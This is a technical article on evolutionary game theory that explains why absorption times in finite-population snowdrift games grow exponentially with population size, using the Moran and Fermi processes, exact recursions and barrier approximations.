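# Absorption times in finite-population snowdrift games and why they grow exponentially with population size

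## Snowdrift games and finite populations

The snowdrift game, also called hawk-dove or chicken, is a two-player game with two strategies in which each player does best by doing the opposite of what the other does. When the members of a large population play it repeatedly and copy whichever strategy earns more, both strategies persist because either one starts to earn more when it becomes rare. In a finite population, however, chance eventually leaves everyone playing the same strategy, and without mutation (individuals switching strategy at random) the lost strategy never comes back. The absorption time is the expected number of steps until this happens. In snowdrift games it grows exponentially with population size, and its length determines whether an observer should expect to find a mixed or a uniform population.

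### Two drivers and a snowdrift

The snowdrift game gets its name from a story, which Szabó and Fáth (2007) tell in their review *Evolutionary games on graphs*. Two drivers are on opposite sides of a snowdrift that blocks the road. Each can shovel (cooperate) or stay in the car (defect). Each driver benefits from getting home, and the work of clearing the road is the cost. If both shovel, they split the cost. If only one shovels, both get home but the shoveller bears the whole cost. If neither shovels, both stay where they are and get nothing.

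If the benefit exceeds the cost, a driver does better to stay in the car when the other driver shovels and to shovel when the other doesn't. If the cost is greater than the benefit but less than twice the benefit, defection is the better choice whatever the other driver does, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma, as Doebeli and Hauert (2005) note in *Models of cooperation based on the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Snowdrift game*.

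The general theory uses four letters for the payoffs. Two of them, b and c, are entries in the payoff table here, not the benefit and cost they stand for in many papers.

| | against a cooperator | against a defector |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperator earns | a = benefit − cost/2 | b = benefit − cost |
| A defector earns | c = benefit | d = 0 |

The inequalities c > a and b > d matter for the dynamics because they make defection the best reply to cooperation and cooperation the best reply to defection. Any two-strategy game with this pattern is a coexistence game. One example is the hawk-dove game, in which two animals contest a resource worth V. Doves share the resource with each other and flee from hawks, while hawks fight each other. Losing a fight reduces an animal's payoff by C, where C > V. If doves are the cooperators, then a = V/2, b = 0, c = V and d = (V − C)/2, so both inequalities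 hold.

Two sets of numbers serve as running examples. Example 1 has benefit 1.5 and cost 1, which gives a = 1, b = 0.5, c = 1.5 and d = 0. Example 2 has benefit 2 and cost 1, which gives a = 1.5, b = 1, c = 2 and d = 0.

### Where an infinite population settles

Evolutionary game theory, which John Maynard Smith and George Price started in the 1970s, replaces the two deliberating players with a population whose members don't need to reason about the game. Traulsen and Hauert's review *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) describes two interpretations. In the biological interpretation, genes fix an individual's strategy and payoff is reproductive success. In the cultural interpretation, people imitate those who do well.

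Take an infinite population in which everyone is equally likely to meet everyone else, and let x be the share of cooperators. The average payoffs are

π_C = ax + b(1 − x) for a cooperator,

π_D = cx + d(1 − x) for a defector,

and the difference between them is

π_C − π_D = (b − d) − (b − d + c − a)x.

This is a straight line. At x = 0 its height is b − d, which is positive, so rare cooperators have the advantage. At x = 1 its height is a − c, which is negative, so rare defectors have it. In between the line crosses zero exactly once, at the coexistence equilibrium

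x* = (b − d) / (b − d + c − a).

The value of x* is 0.5/(0.5 + 0.5) = 1/2 for Example 1 and 1/(1 + 0.5) = 2/3 for Example 2. In terms of the story's cost and benefit, x* = 1 − cost/(2 × benefit − cost), the form Doebeli and Hauert give. Only the ratio of cost to benefit matters, so we can set the cost to 1 and vary the benefit with little loss of generality, as *Evolutionary dynamics in finite populations with zealots* (2013) does.

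That the two strategies earn the same at x* does not yet show that a population goes there. For this one needs a rule of motion, and the standard one is the replicator equation. Under it a strategy's share grows at a rate equal to its payoff minus the population's average payoff. With two strategies this comes to

dx/dt = x(1 − x)(π_C − π_D) = x(1 − x)(b − d + c − a)(x* − x).

In a mixed population every factor before the last bracket is positive, so the change has the same sign as x* − x. Cooperators therefore increase below x* and decrease above it. Small displacements from x* shrink exponentially at the rate x*(1 − x*)(b − d + c − a), which is 1/4 in Example 1 and 1/3 in Example 2. The points x = 0 and x = 1 are also equilibria, but they are unstable, because even a tiny share of the missing strategy makes the population move toward x*.

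The mixture is stable, but everyone earns less at this equilibrium than they would in a population of cooperators (0.75 instead of 1 in Example 1, and 1.33 instead of 1.5 in Example 2). For this reason Doebeli and Hauert still class the snowdrift game as a social dilemma.

### Payoffs in a finite population

Now let the population have N members, i of them cooperators. Nobody plays against themselves, so a cooperator faces i − 1 other cooperators and a defector faces i. The average payoffs become

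π_C(i) = [a(i − 1) + b(N − i)] / (N − 1),

π_D(i) = [ci + d(N − i − 1)] / (N − 1).

The payoff difference is still linear in i, the number of cooperators. It is (N/2 − 1 − i)/(N − 1) for Example 1 and (N − 1.5 − 1.5i)/(N − 1) for Example 2. It equals zero at i = N/2 − 1 and i = 2N/3 − 1 respectively, each one cooperator fewer than the infinite-population value. With 100 players in Example 1, cooperators and defectors earn equal payoffs when there are 49 cooperators instead of 50.

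A shift of one is negligible in a large population, but it can eliminate coexistence in a very small one. In Example 1 with N = 4, a lone cooperator earns as much as each of the three defectors, so being rare brings no advantage until the population exceeds four. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics in Finite Populations* (Taylor, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2004) shows a similar effect for a = 1.9, b = 1.1, c = 2 and d = 1. This is a coexistence game in an infinite population, but defectors earn more than cooperators at every composition in populations of up to 10.

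### One step of the Moran process and of the Fermi process

Payoffs alone do not determine how a finite population changes. One also needs an updating rule, and two are common.

The Moran process comes from population genetics. In each step one individual reproduces, with a probability proportional to its fitness, and the copy replaces an individual drawn at random. Fitness is f = 1 − w + wπ, where π is the individual's payoff and w, between 0 and 1, is the selection intensity, a measure of how strongly payoffs affect reproduction. At w = 0 the game has no effect, and at w = 1 fitness equals payoff. The number of cooperators rises by one if the parent is a cooperator and the individual it displaces is a defector, which happens with probability

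T⁺(i) = [i f_C / (i f_C + (N − i) f_D)] × (N − i)/N.

It falls by one in the opposite case, with probability

T⁻(i) = [(N − i) f_D / (i f_C + (N − i) f_D)] × i/N.

At each step, the number of cooperators falls by one with probability T⁻, rises by one with probability T⁺, and otherwise stays the same. Since T⁻/T⁺ = f_D/f_C, the odds of losing a cooperator rather than gaining one depend only on the ratio of defector fitness to cooperator fitness.

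The Fermi process is a model of imitation. Traulsen, Nowak and Pacheco (2006) set it out in *Stochastic Dynamics of Invasion and Fixation* under the name pairwise comparison; the other name refers to the Fermi function of statistical physics. In each step a randomly drawn individual compares its payoff with that of a second one, the model, and copies the model's strategy with probability 1/(1 + e^(−β(π_model − π_own))). The selection intensity is now β, which can be any number from zero upwards. At β = 0 the individual tosses a coin. As β grows it becomes ever more certain to copy a better-paid model and to ignore a worse-paid one. The probabilities of gaining and losing a cooperator are

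T⁺(i) = (i/N) × ((N − i)/N) × 1/(1 + e^(−β(π_C − π_D))),

T⁻(i) = (i/N) × ((N − i)/N) × 1/(1 + e^(β(π_C − π_D))),

and their ratio is T⁻/T⁺ = e^(−β(π_C − π_D)).

The running examples use the Fermi process with β = 1, which makes selection fairly mild. In Example 1 the average payoffs never differ by much more than 0.5, so an individual copies another with a higher payoff with a probability of at most about 0.62. Values of β from different papers are not always directly comparable. Traulsen and colleagues sum each individual's payoffs over all opponents instead of averaging them, so their β of 0.05 in a population of 20 corresponds to a β of about 1 with averaged payoffs.

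The choice of the Fermi process has to do with the zero in the payoff table. The Moran process requires positive fitness, but at w = 1 defectors who meet only each other have zero fitness. In Example 1 with 100 players, one of them a cooperator, the cooperator's fitness is 0.5. Each defector's is 1.5/99, or about 0.015, all of it from meeting the cooperator, so the cooperator is 33 times as fit as a defector. Adding 1 to every entry in the payoff table leaves the payoff differences between the strategies unchanged but reduces this ratio to about 1.5. With the original payoffs, if the last cooperator disappears, every player's fitness is zero and reproduction in proportion to fitness is undefined.

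The Fermi process avoids these problems. For the same population, a gain is 1.62 times as likely as a loss, with or without the added constant. Altrock and Traulsen (2008) point out in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection* that adding a constant to all payoffs changes nothing under this rule, and that multiplying all payoffs by a factor has the same effect as multiplying β by that factor. Defining fitness as e^(wπ), an option Traulsen and Hauert mention, also fixes the Moran process. Fitness is then always positive, and the ratio T⁻/T⁺ takes the same form as in the Fermi process.

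### Drift

Under both rules, the population gains or loses at most one cooperator per step. In the Fermi process, the probability of a change is i(N − i)/N², whatever the payoffs. When the population is evenly split, the chosen pair differs in strategy in half of the steps on average, but copying occurs in only half of those cases, so the population changes in one step out of four. Selection affects only whether a change is more likely to be a gain or a loss. In Example 1, with 30 cooperators among 100 players, well below equilibrium, about 55% of changes are gains and 45% are losses.

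Those 45 go against selection, and a streak of them can carry the population away from x*. Random change in a population's composition that results from its finite size is what biologists call drift. (Physicists use the same word for the systematic part of the motion, the part that biologists call selection, and Traulsen and Hauert warn of the confusion.)

Drift weakens as the population grows because each step changes the share of cooperators by only 1/N, and over many steps the random changes largely cancel while the systematic ones add up. As N goes to infinity, with time measured in units of N steps, the finite model approaches the infinite one, in which only the average motion dx/dt = T⁺ − T⁻ remains. For the Fermi process, this equals x(1 − x) tanh(β(π_C − π_D)/2), which always has the same sign as the right-hand side of the replicator equation and vanishes at the same x*. For small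 β, the two are proportional.

### Why no mixture lasts

When i = 0 or i = N, everyone plays the same strategy, and the population is in a homogeneous state. Both T⁺ and T⁻ are zero because nobody plays the other strategy, so it can't be copied or inherited. Without mutation, both homogeneous states are absorbing, meaning that the population never leaves one after entering it. A strategy reaches fixation when it takes over the whole population.

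A population cannot avoid both of these states indefinitely, even though selection in a coexistence game pushes away from them. From any mixed state, there is a positive probability of losing one cooperator after another until none remain. In Example 1 with ten players, five of them cooperators, the chance of losing a cooperator at each of the next five steps is about four in a million.

This probability is small, but the population has unlimited chances to reach an edge. Let δ be the smallest probability, over all mixed starting points, of reaching an edge within N − 1 steps. Since there are finitely many mixed states and such a run is possible from each, δ is greater than zero. The probability of remaining mixed through m successive blocks of N − 1 steps is then at most (1 − δ)^m, which goes to zero as m increases. Absorption is therefore certain, and the expected time to reach it is at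 most (N − 1)/δ steps. The argument requires finite β. With infinitely strong selection, individuals never copy others with lower payoffs, and a population large enough for coexistence would stay near x* indefinitely.

The bound is far too loose to serve as an estimate because most populations move back and forth before reaching the boundary rather than moving straight to it.

### Counting time

Time in these models is measured in updating steps, each of which gives one individual the chance to reproduce or imitate. N steps make a generation, because each individual then has one turn on average. Without selection, a Moran population changes composition twice as often per step as a Fermi population, in which half of all comparisons between different strategies end with no copying. Altrock and Traulsen also mention a version of the Fermi process in which either member of the pair may copy the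 other, which halves all times. Factors of two like these do not affect how absorption time grows with N.

### Coexistence for ever, or never

The two models seem to contradict each other. According to the replicator equation, a mixed population approaches x* and stays there forever, but in a finite population, however large, the mixture is certain to end. Traulsen and colleagues drew attention to this contrast for the snowdrift game, and researchers had already disagreed about how much it matters. Taylor and colleagues cite researchers who simulated the hawk-dove game in the late 1990s and stressed how different finite populations can be from the replicator equation. They also cite a 2000 reply by Ficici and Pollack, who thought the two made fairly similar predictions.

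The conflict comes from the order of two limits. For fixed N, the population becomes homogeneous with probability one as time goes to infinity, but over any fixed time it follows the replicator equation arbitrarily closely as N grows. Which description fits a given population depends on how long it has been evolving relative to its absorption time. Antal and Scheuring (2006) showed in *Fixation of strategies for an evolutionary game in finite populations* that the time to fixation in coexistence games grows exponentially with N, so a large population stays mixed for any practical length of time, even though it is certain to become homogeneous eventually.

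## How absorption times are calculated exactly

Each step changes the number i of cooperators by at most one, so i follows a birth-death chain, a random walk on the states 0 to N that ends when it reaches 0 or N. The expected absorption time can be calculated exactly because its value from any state between 0 and N depends only on its values from the two neighbouring states and on T⁺(i) and T⁻(i), the probabilities that i rises or falls by one in a step. The game and the updating rule affect the calculation only through these probabilities.

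### The fixation probability

Let φ_i be the probability that cooperators eventually take over a population that starts with i of them. Clearly φ_0 = 0 and φ_N = 1. From any mixed state the next step leads down, up or nowhere, and the chance of winning is then whatever it is from the new place:

φ_i = T⁻(i) φ_{i−1} + T⁺(i) φ_{i+1} + (1 − T⁻(i) − T⁺(i)) φ_i.

The steps in which nothing happens cancel, which leaves

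φ_{i+1} − φ_i = [T⁻(i)/T⁺(i)] × (φ_i − φ_{i−1}).

So each additional cooperator improves the odds of a takeover by the previous improvement times the backward-to-forward ratio at that place. The products of these ratios appear in everything that follows:

q_k = [T⁻(1)/T⁺(1)] × [T⁻(2)/T⁺(2)] × … × [T⁻(k)/T⁺(k)], with q_0 = 1.

In this notation φ_{k+1} − φ_k = q_k φ_1. The N improvements from φ_0 to φ_N must add up to 1, so

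φ_1 = 1 / (q_0 + q_1 + … + q_{N−1}),

φ_i = (q_0 + … + q_{i−1}) / (q_0 + … + q_{N−1}).

q_k shrinks as k increases where selection favours cooperators, because the ratio is below 1 there, and grows where selection favours defectors. In a coexistence game with more than a few players, q_k therefore falls until about the coexistence equilibrium and then rises. For the Fermi process, the product becomes a sum in the exponent, giving q_k = e^(−β × the sum of payoff differences from 1 to k). In Example 1, this is q_k = e^(−k(N−3−k)/(2(N−1))).

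A lone defector among cooperators takes over with probability 1 − φ_{N−1}, which equals q_{N−1}φ_1. The last product, q_{N−1}, is therefore the lone defector's chance of taking over divided by the lone cooperator's, as Traulsen and Hauert point out. In Example 1 this ratio is e, about 2.72, whatever the population size. With 100 players, a lone cooperator takes over 10% of the time and a lone defector 28%. In Example 2 the ratio is e^(1.5−N/4), and with 100 players a lone cooperator takes over 62% of the time and a lone defector about 4 times in 100 billion.

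A single cooperator has a 62% chance of taking over the population even though selection favours a mixture. Antal and Scheuring were surprised to find a similar result in the Moran process, where this chance can stay well above zero however large the population becomes. A high chance of takeover is compatible with selection for a mixture because φ_i is only the probability that cooperators eventually take over, which may take an extremely long time.

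### The absorption time

Let t_i be the absorption time from i cooperators. One step always passes, and then the remaining time is that of the new place:

t_i = 1 + T⁻(i) t_{i−1} + T⁺(i) t_{i+1} + (1 − T⁻(i) − T⁺(i)) t_i,

with t_0 = t_N = 0. Rearranging as before gives

t_{i+1} − t_i = [T⁻(i)/T⁺(i)] × (t_i − t_{i−1}) − 1/T⁺(i).

This is the recursion for the fixation probability with one extra term for the passing of time. To solve it, treat t_1 as unknown, work upwards from place to place, and choose t_1 so that t_N comes out as zero. Alcalde Cuesta, Guerberoff and Lozano Rojo (2026), in *Absorption and fixation times for evolutionary processes on graphs*, write the solution for the Moran process in a form that holds for any walk of this kind:

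t_i = φ_i A_N − A_i,

where A_i is the sum of q_k / (q_l T⁺(l)) over all pairs with 1 ≤ l ≤ k ≤ i − 1 (so A_1 = 0).

A computer evaluates this quickly even for thousands of players. Antal and Scheuring thought it hopeless to look for a closed formula for general payoffs and any N, so researchers use approximations for large N.

### Four players by hand

Example 1 with N = 4 and β = 1 is small enough to solve by hand. The payoff difference is (1 − i)/3, and the step probabilities follow from it.

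| Cooperators i | Payoff difference | T⁺(i) | T⁻(i) | T⁻(i)/T⁺(i) | q_i |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0938 | 0.0938 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | −1/3 | 0.1044 | 0.1456 | 1.396 | 1.396 |
| 3 | −2/3 | 0.0636 | 0.1239 | 1.948 | 2.718 |

With one cooperator or with three, the composition changes in 3 steps out of 16, so the population stays put for 16/3 steps on average. With two cooperators it changes in one step out of four and stays put for 4. When it does change, the ratio column gives the odds of the direction. The three equations are

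t_1 = 16/3 + 0.5 t_2,

t_2 = 4 + 0.583 t_1 + 0.417 t_3,

t_3 = 16/3 + 0.661 t_2.

Substituting the outer two equations into the middle one gives t_2 = 9.33 + 0.567 t_2, so t_2 = 21.56 steps. Without selection, each direction has probability one half, so the middle equation becomes t_2 = 9.33 + 0.5 t_2 and t_2 = 18.67 steps.

At this size, selection delays absorption by only about 15%. One reason is that a lone cooperator has no payoff advantage when N = 4, so selection doesn't keep the population from becoming all defectors. It only works against the loss of the last defector, when two out of three changes return the population to an even split. Selection has a clearer effect on which strategy takes over. The products sum to 1 + 1 + 1.396 + 2.718 = 6.114, so cooperators take over from an even split with probability 2/6.114 = 0.33 instead of one half.

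### The time a successful takeover needs

Authors use "fixation time" for two different things. Some mean the absorption time t_i, which covers all runs, and Traulsen and Hauert call this the unconditional fixation time. Others mean the conditional fixation time, the average over only those runs in which a given strategy wins. The fixation probability connects them. If t_i^C and t_i^D are the conditional times for a takeover by cooperators and by defectors, then

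t_i = φ_i t_i^C + (1 − φ_i) t_i^D.

In the four-player example, a lone cooperator takes over with probability 0.164 and needs 26.9 steps on average when it does. Otherwise it disappears, after 14.0 steps on average. Weighting these two averages by their probabilities gives the absorption time, 16.1 steps.

In larger populations the difference can be huge. In Example 2 with 100 players, a lone cooperator's line dies out in 38% of runs, typically within a few hundred steps. In the rest, cooperators multiply, the population settles near the coexistence equilibrium, and cooperators take about three million steps to win. The absorption time from this start is an average over both kinds of run, a little under two million steps, and is typical of neither.

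The equations for the conditional time look like those for the absorption time. Multiply each conditional time by the probability of the outcome, so that the unknown becomes φ_i t_i^C, and the recursion is the same except that each step adds φ_i instead of 1, because only that fraction of the runs counts. For a single mutant, Antal and Scheuring solved it exactly. In the notation used here, their formula is

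t_fix = the sum, over n from 1 to N − 1, of φ_n (1 − φ_n) / (φ_1 q_n T⁺(n)).

Each term is the average number of steps the population spends with exactly n cooperators on the way to the takeover. For the four players, the terms are 8.9, 9.2 and 8.7, which add up to the 26.9 steps above.

### The benchmark without selection

Without selection all the ratios are 1, so every q_k is 1 and φ_n = n/N. In the Moran process T⁺(n) is then n(N − n)/N², and every term of the formula reduces to N. A successful mutant's descendants spend N steps, one generation, at each of the N − 1 mixed compositions, and

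t_fix = N(N − 1).

For 100 individuals this is 9,900 steps. A walk that moved at every step, with equal chances up and down, would need (N² − 1)/3 steps, about a third as many. The remaining steps leave the composition unchanged. They are especially common near the edges, where the newborn usually replaces an individual of its own kind. The Fermi process changes composition half as often, so the benchmark doubles to 2N(N − 1), as Altrock and Traulsen calculate. For four players that is 24 steps, against 26.9 with selection.

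Antal and Scheuring call fixation slow if it takes more than N(N − 1) steps and fast if it takes fewer. They evaluated their formula for about 50,000 random payoff tables at each population size from 2 to 100. Whenever a lone mutant of each strategy had a better chance of taking over than the 1/N it would have without selection, fixation took at least N(N − 1) steps. That this holds in general remained a conjecture. With two individuals, the payoffs don't affect the fixation time, because the only mixed state lasts two steps on average in any game.

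Without selection, the absorption time of a single mutant is much shorter than the conditional fixation time, because 99 out of 100 mutants vanish in a population of 100, most of them early. In the Moran process, the mean absorption time is N(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(N − 1)) steps. For large N this grows like N ln N, the approximation in the textbook treatment *Nonequilibrium Statistical Mechanics* (2026). For 100 individuals, absorption takes 518 steps from a single mutant and about 6,900 from an even split. Comparisons with the neutral case therefore have to use the same starting number of mutants and count the same runs, either all of them or only those in which the mutant fixes. All of these times grow at most like N², whereas absorption times in coexistence games grow exponentially with N.

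### Why both mutants need the same time

Antal and Scheuring derived the conditional fixation time t_fix separately for a lone cooperator among defectors and for a lone defector among cooperators, and got the same expression. The two times are therefore equal for every game, population size and selection intensity. In Example 2 with 100 players, the lone cooperator is about 16 billion times as likely as the lone defector to take over the population, but each needs about three million steps when it succeeds.

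The proof starts with any run in which a lone cooperator's strategy wins. Removing the final step, from N − 1 to N cooperators, leaves a path from 1 to N − 1 through mixed states. Reversing this path and adding a step from 1 to 0 gives a run of the same length in which a lone defector's strategy wins. With four players, for instance, the run 1, 2, 1, 2, 3, 4 becomes 3, 2, 1, 2, 1, 0. Each successful run of one mutant therefore has exactly one partner among the successful runs of the other.

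A run that ends with all cooperators crosses each link between neighbouring places upwards once more than downwards. If we pair each downward crossing with an upward crossing of the same link, one upward crossing per link is left over. Reversing the run swaps the two crossings in each pair, so the pairs contribute the same factor to the probabilities of the run and its partner. Steps in which nothing happens also contribute the same factor to both. The two probabilities therefore differ only in the factor from the unpaired crossings, which is T⁺(1) × … × T⁺(N − 1) for the original run and T⁻(1) × … × T⁻(N − 1) for its partner.

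Each successful run by one mutant is paired with a successful run by the other, and the ratio of their probabilities is q_{N−1}, whatever the length of the runs. This factor therefore cancels when only successful runs are considered.

A disadvantaged mutant that succeeds therefore does so as quickly as a favoured one. This is plausible because it succeeds only in runs where random changes repeatedly increase its numbers. Population geneticists found a version of this result in the 1970s using diffusion approximations, which treat the share of a gene as a continuous variable. They showed that a mildly harmful mutation and the corresponding beneficial one take equally long on average to spread through a population.

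### Where the equality holds

Because partners have the same length, the time has the same probability distribution for both mutants, not only the same average, as Antal and Scheuring note at the end of their appendix. Taylor, Iwasa and Nowak (2006) found the equality independently in *A symmetry of fixation times in evolutionary dynamics* and proved it for full distributions in a wider class of processes.

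The proof needs two conditions. First, each homogeneous state must be accessible from only one mixed state, the one with a single mutant left. Second, moves among mixed states must satisfy detailed balance, which means each state can be given a positive weight so that the starting state's weight times the probability of the move is the same for a move and its reverse. The Moran and Fermi processes meet both conditions, as does any walk that moves at most one place at a time and can move both ways between neighbouring mixed states.

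The Wright-Fisher process, another standard model of population genetics, meets neither condition in general. It replaces the entire population at once, drawing N offspring at random with probabilities that depend on the parents' fitness, so the number of cooperators can jump from any mixed state to any other state, including 0 or N. Taylor and colleagues compared the average conditional times for four games, including hawk-dove, in populations of five. Under the Moran process, the two mutants' times were equal at every selection intensity. Under the Wright-Fisher process, they were nearly equal when selection was weak and differed more as it strengthened, except in the game without payoff differences.

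The symmetry also depends on the number of initial mutants. The same authors found different times for two initial cooperators and two initial defectors even in the Moran process. Reversing a path from two cooperators to full cooperation gives a path that starts with one defector, not two, so the reversal argument no longer works. On networks, where offspring can only replace neighbours, Alcalde Cuesta and colleagues conclude that the Moran process keeps the symmetry only if everyone is connected to everyone else or the population forms a ring.

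### From the mean to the full distribution

The recursions give mean times, which can be a poor guide to a single run. In *When the mean is not enough*, Ashcroft, Traulsen and Galla (2015) calculated full distributions of conditional fixation times for populations of 100 that start with ten mutants. The distributions were so broad and skewed that the mean did not describe them well.

The method uses the matrix of transition rates among the mixed states in a continuous-time version of the model. Reversing the signs of its eigenvalues gives N − 1 positive decay rates. For a single mutant, the time of a successful takeover has the same distribution as the sum of N − 1 independent waiting times, each exponentially distributed with one of these rates. With more initial mutants, the sum omits some of these waiting times at random. Only the total has the right distribution; the individual waiting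 times do not correspond to particular numbers of cooperators. This also shows why the two mutants' times are equal, since the decay rates are properties of the whole matrix and do not depend on which end the walk starts from.

The calculation takes a number of operations proportional to N³. Simulation takes far more computation in large coexistence games, because it has to run every step until fixation.

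## Why the time grows exponentially with population size

The exact formulas give the absorption time for any one population size, but they don't easily show how it grows with N. To get from the coexistence equilibrium x* to a homogeneous state, a population has to lose or gain a number of cooperators proportional to N, and selection opposes every step. The odds against each step multiply, so the chance that an excursion from x* reaches an edge shrinks exponentially with N, and the absorption time grows exponentially. Cremer, Reichenbach and Frey (2009) explain the long life of mixed populations in the snowdrift game this way in *The edge of neutral evolution in social dilemmas*.

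### The odds of an excursion

The small probability of 49 losses in a row does not by itself explain the exponential growth. Such a run is exponentially unlikely even without selection, when every change is a coin toss, yet in that case the absorption time grows only like N². There are so many routes to the edge that their number makes up for the small probability of each.

To isolate the effect of selection, compare each route with the same route in reverse, as in the proof that both mutants need the same time. Reversing a route from just below x* to all-defect gives a route by which the descendants of a lone cooperator multiply until they reach the equilibrium. The probabilities of the two routes differ by a factor of T⁻/T⁺ for each composition between the edge and the equilibrium, and the product of these factors is q_k. Since the factor is the same for every route, it also relates the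 total probabilities:

chance of reaching 0 from k before k + 1 = q_k × chance of reaching k + 1 from 1 before 0.

In Example 1 with 100 players, a lone cooperator's strategy has a 37% chance of spreading to the equilibrium of 49 players, and q_48 is 6.9 in a million. Multiplying the two gives the chance that a population that has just dropped from 49 cooperators to 48 loses all of them before it returns to 49, which is about one in 390,000. With 200 players, the corresponding chance is about one in 100 billion, so doubling the population roughly squares the chance. Without selection, doubling the population would only about halve it, from one in 49 to one in 99.

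### Barriers

The logarithm of q_k is a sum of k terms, and in a large population this sum is close to N times an integral:

ln q_k ≈ N × U(k/N), where U(x) = the integral of ln(T⁻/T⁺) from 0 to x.

Doering, Sargsyan and Sander work out the error for a broad class of processes, including models of epidemics, in *Extinction times for birth-death processes*. Replacing the sum by the integral changes q_k by a factor that approaches a constant as N grows, so the approximation gets the rate of exponential growth right. In Example 1, the exact value is 6.9 in a million and the integral gives 3.7 in a million. The ratio stays at about 1.9 in larger populations.

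U can be pictured as the height of a landscape in which selection pushes the population downhill. In a coexistence game, U falls from zero at x = 0 to its lowest point at x* and then rises again until x = 1. The barriers are the heights of the two edges above the bottom of this valley:

h_D = U(0) − U(x*) towards all-defect,

h_C = U(1) − U(x*) towards all-cooperate.

A barrier is the accumulated selection, per head of population, that drift must overcome to reach that edge.

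In the Fermi process, ln(T⁺/T⁻) is β times the payoff difference, which is a straight line that crosses zero at x*. The barriers are therefore the areas of two triangles. The one towards all-defect has base x* and height β(b − d), and the one towards all-cooperate has base 1 − x* and height β(c − a). Inserting the formula for x* gives

h_D = β(b − d)² / [2(b − d + c − a)],

h_C = β(c − a)² / [2(b − d + c − a)].

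| | x* | Barrier towards all-defect | Barrier towards all-cooperate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Example 1 | 1/2 | 1/8 | 1/8 |
| Example 2 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 1/12 |

Rare defectors have an advantage of 0.5 in both examples, but the barrier towards all-cooperate is lower in Example 2. The equilibrium there is closer to all-cooperate, so selection opposes drift over only a third of the range, compared with half in Example 1.

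### From the barriers to the absorption time

The absorption time is the sum of the times that the population spends at each composition, a form that Altrock, Traulsen and Galla (2012), in *The mechanics of stochastic slowdown in evolutionary games*, use to find out which compositions cause delays. Let L_n be the sum of the products from q_0 to q_{n−1}, and R_n the sum of those from q_n to q_{N−1}. A population that has reached n cooperators will spend on average

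s_n = [1 / (q_n T⁺(n))] × [L_n R_n / (L_n + R_n)]

steps at that composition before absorption, counting all its returns. These are the same terms that add up to Antal and Scheuring's conditional fixation time. A population that starts near x* almost certainly visits all the nearby compositions, and those turn out to supply nearly the whole sum, so its absorption time is close to the conditional fixation time of a single mutant.

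The factor 1/q_n is approximately e^(−N U(n/N)), which is largest at the bottom of the valley. Near the bottom, U is a parabola, and so

1/q_n ≈ e^(N h_D) × e^(−κ(n − Nx*)²/(2N)),

where κ is the curvature of U at x*. It equals β(b − d + c − a) in the Fermi process. The second factor is a bell curve in n with standard deviation √(N/κ), or 10 cooperators in Example 1 with 100 players. Adding up the whole curve gives √(2πN/κ) times its peak. This way of estimating a sum from the neighbourhood of its largest term is the method of steepest descent.

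The other factors hardly change across the width of the bell curve. T⁺(n) is close to its value at x*. L_n comes almost entirely from the first few products, near all-defect, and approaches a constant as N grows. R_n comes almost entirely from the last few products, near all-cooperate, and is proportional to e^(N U(1)) = e^(N(h_C − h_D)). The fraction L_n R_n / (L_n + R_n) is always between min(L_n, R_n)/2 and min(L_n, R_n).

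If h_D is the smaller barrier, the smaller sum is L_n, a constant, and the total grows like √N e^(N h_D). If h_C is smaller, the smaller sum is R_n, which turns e^(N h_D) into e^(N h_C). With equal barriers both sums matter, but that affects only the constant. In every case

absorption time ≈ constant × √N × e^(N × the smaller barrier).

Antal and Scheuring derived this law for the Moran process. The factor √N arises because an excursion starts from the equilibrium composition, and the population is there for only about one step in √N, since it spreads its time over a number of compositions proportional to √N.

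Apart from this factor, adding 8 players multiplies the absorption time by e in Example 1, and adding about 18 multiplies it by ten. In Example 2, the corresponding numbers are 12 and 28.

### Why the smaller barrier sets the time

Mobilia and Assaf (2009), in *Fixation in Evolutionary Games under Non-Vanishing Selection*, reached the same law by another method, which they explain at length in *Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games* (2010). They start from the quasi-stationary distribution, the stable spread of compositions in a population that has not yet been absorbed, and calculate how fast probability leaks out of it into each homogeneous state. The rate is proportional to e^(−N h_D)/√N for all-defect and to e^(−N h_C)/√N for all-cooperate. The absorption time is one divided by the sum of the two rates.

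In a large population with unequal barriers, one leak is so much faster than the other that it alone determines the absorption time. In Example 2, the ratio of the leak into all-defect to the leak into all-cooperate shrinks like e^(−N/4). The ratio of a lone defector's chance of taking over to a lone cooperator's shrinks at the same rate, so a large population that starts near x* in this game almost always ends with everyone cooperating.

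The term "conditional fixation time" refers to two different quantities that are not comparable. Assaf and Mobilia use it for the inverse of a single leak rate, which grows like e^(N/3) for all-defect in Example 2. Antal and Scheuring use it for the average duration of the runs that end in a given state. For all-defect in Example 2, this average grows only like e^(N/12), because a population that has not reached all-defect well after that time has almost certainly reached all-cooperate instead.

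The difference in height between the two edges also matters when comparing finite and infinite models. In *Dynamical compatibility for finite and infinite population models used in genetics*, Chalub and Souza (2025) use a weak-selection version of U, which they call the fitness potential. They count the two models as compatible only if a large population that starts in the mixture keeps a real chance of ending in either homogeneous state. A two-player hawk-dove game whose equilibrium is not at 1/2 fails this test because one edge is lower than the other. The test concerns only where the population ends up, and with a fixed selection intensity, the mixture in such a game still lasts for a time that grows exponentially with population size.

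### The barriers in the Moran process

In the Moran process, T⁻/T⁺ is the ratio of defector fitness to cooperator fitness, so U(x) is the integral of ln(f_D/f_C) from 0 to x. Antal and Scheuring solved this integral for w = 1, and Assaf and Mobilia did so for any selection intensity. Write A, B, C and D for 1 − w + wa, 1 − w + wb, 1 − w + wc and 1 − w + wd. Then f_C(x) = Ax + B(1 − x), f_D(x) = Cx + D(1 − x) and, up to a constant that cancels in the barriers,

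U(x) = [B/(B − A) − x] ln f_C(x) + [D/(C − D) + x] ln f_D(x).

When w is small but much larger than 1/N, the logarithm of the fitness ratio is close to w times the payoff difference, so the barriers are the same as in the Fermi process with w in place of β.

With stronger selection, the Moran and Fermi processes can differ greatly. For Example 1 with w = 1, the Moran barriers are ln(3/2), about 0.41, towards all-defect and ln(9/8), about 0.12, towards all-cooperate, whereas both Fermi barriers are 0.125. The Moran barrier towards all-defect is so high because defectors have almost no fitness when cooperators are rare. Adding 1 to every payoff doesn't change the Fermi barriers, but it lowers the Moran barriers to 0.09 and 0.06, so the exponential growth rate of the Moran absorption time in N about halves.

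### A shortcut that gives the wrong exponent

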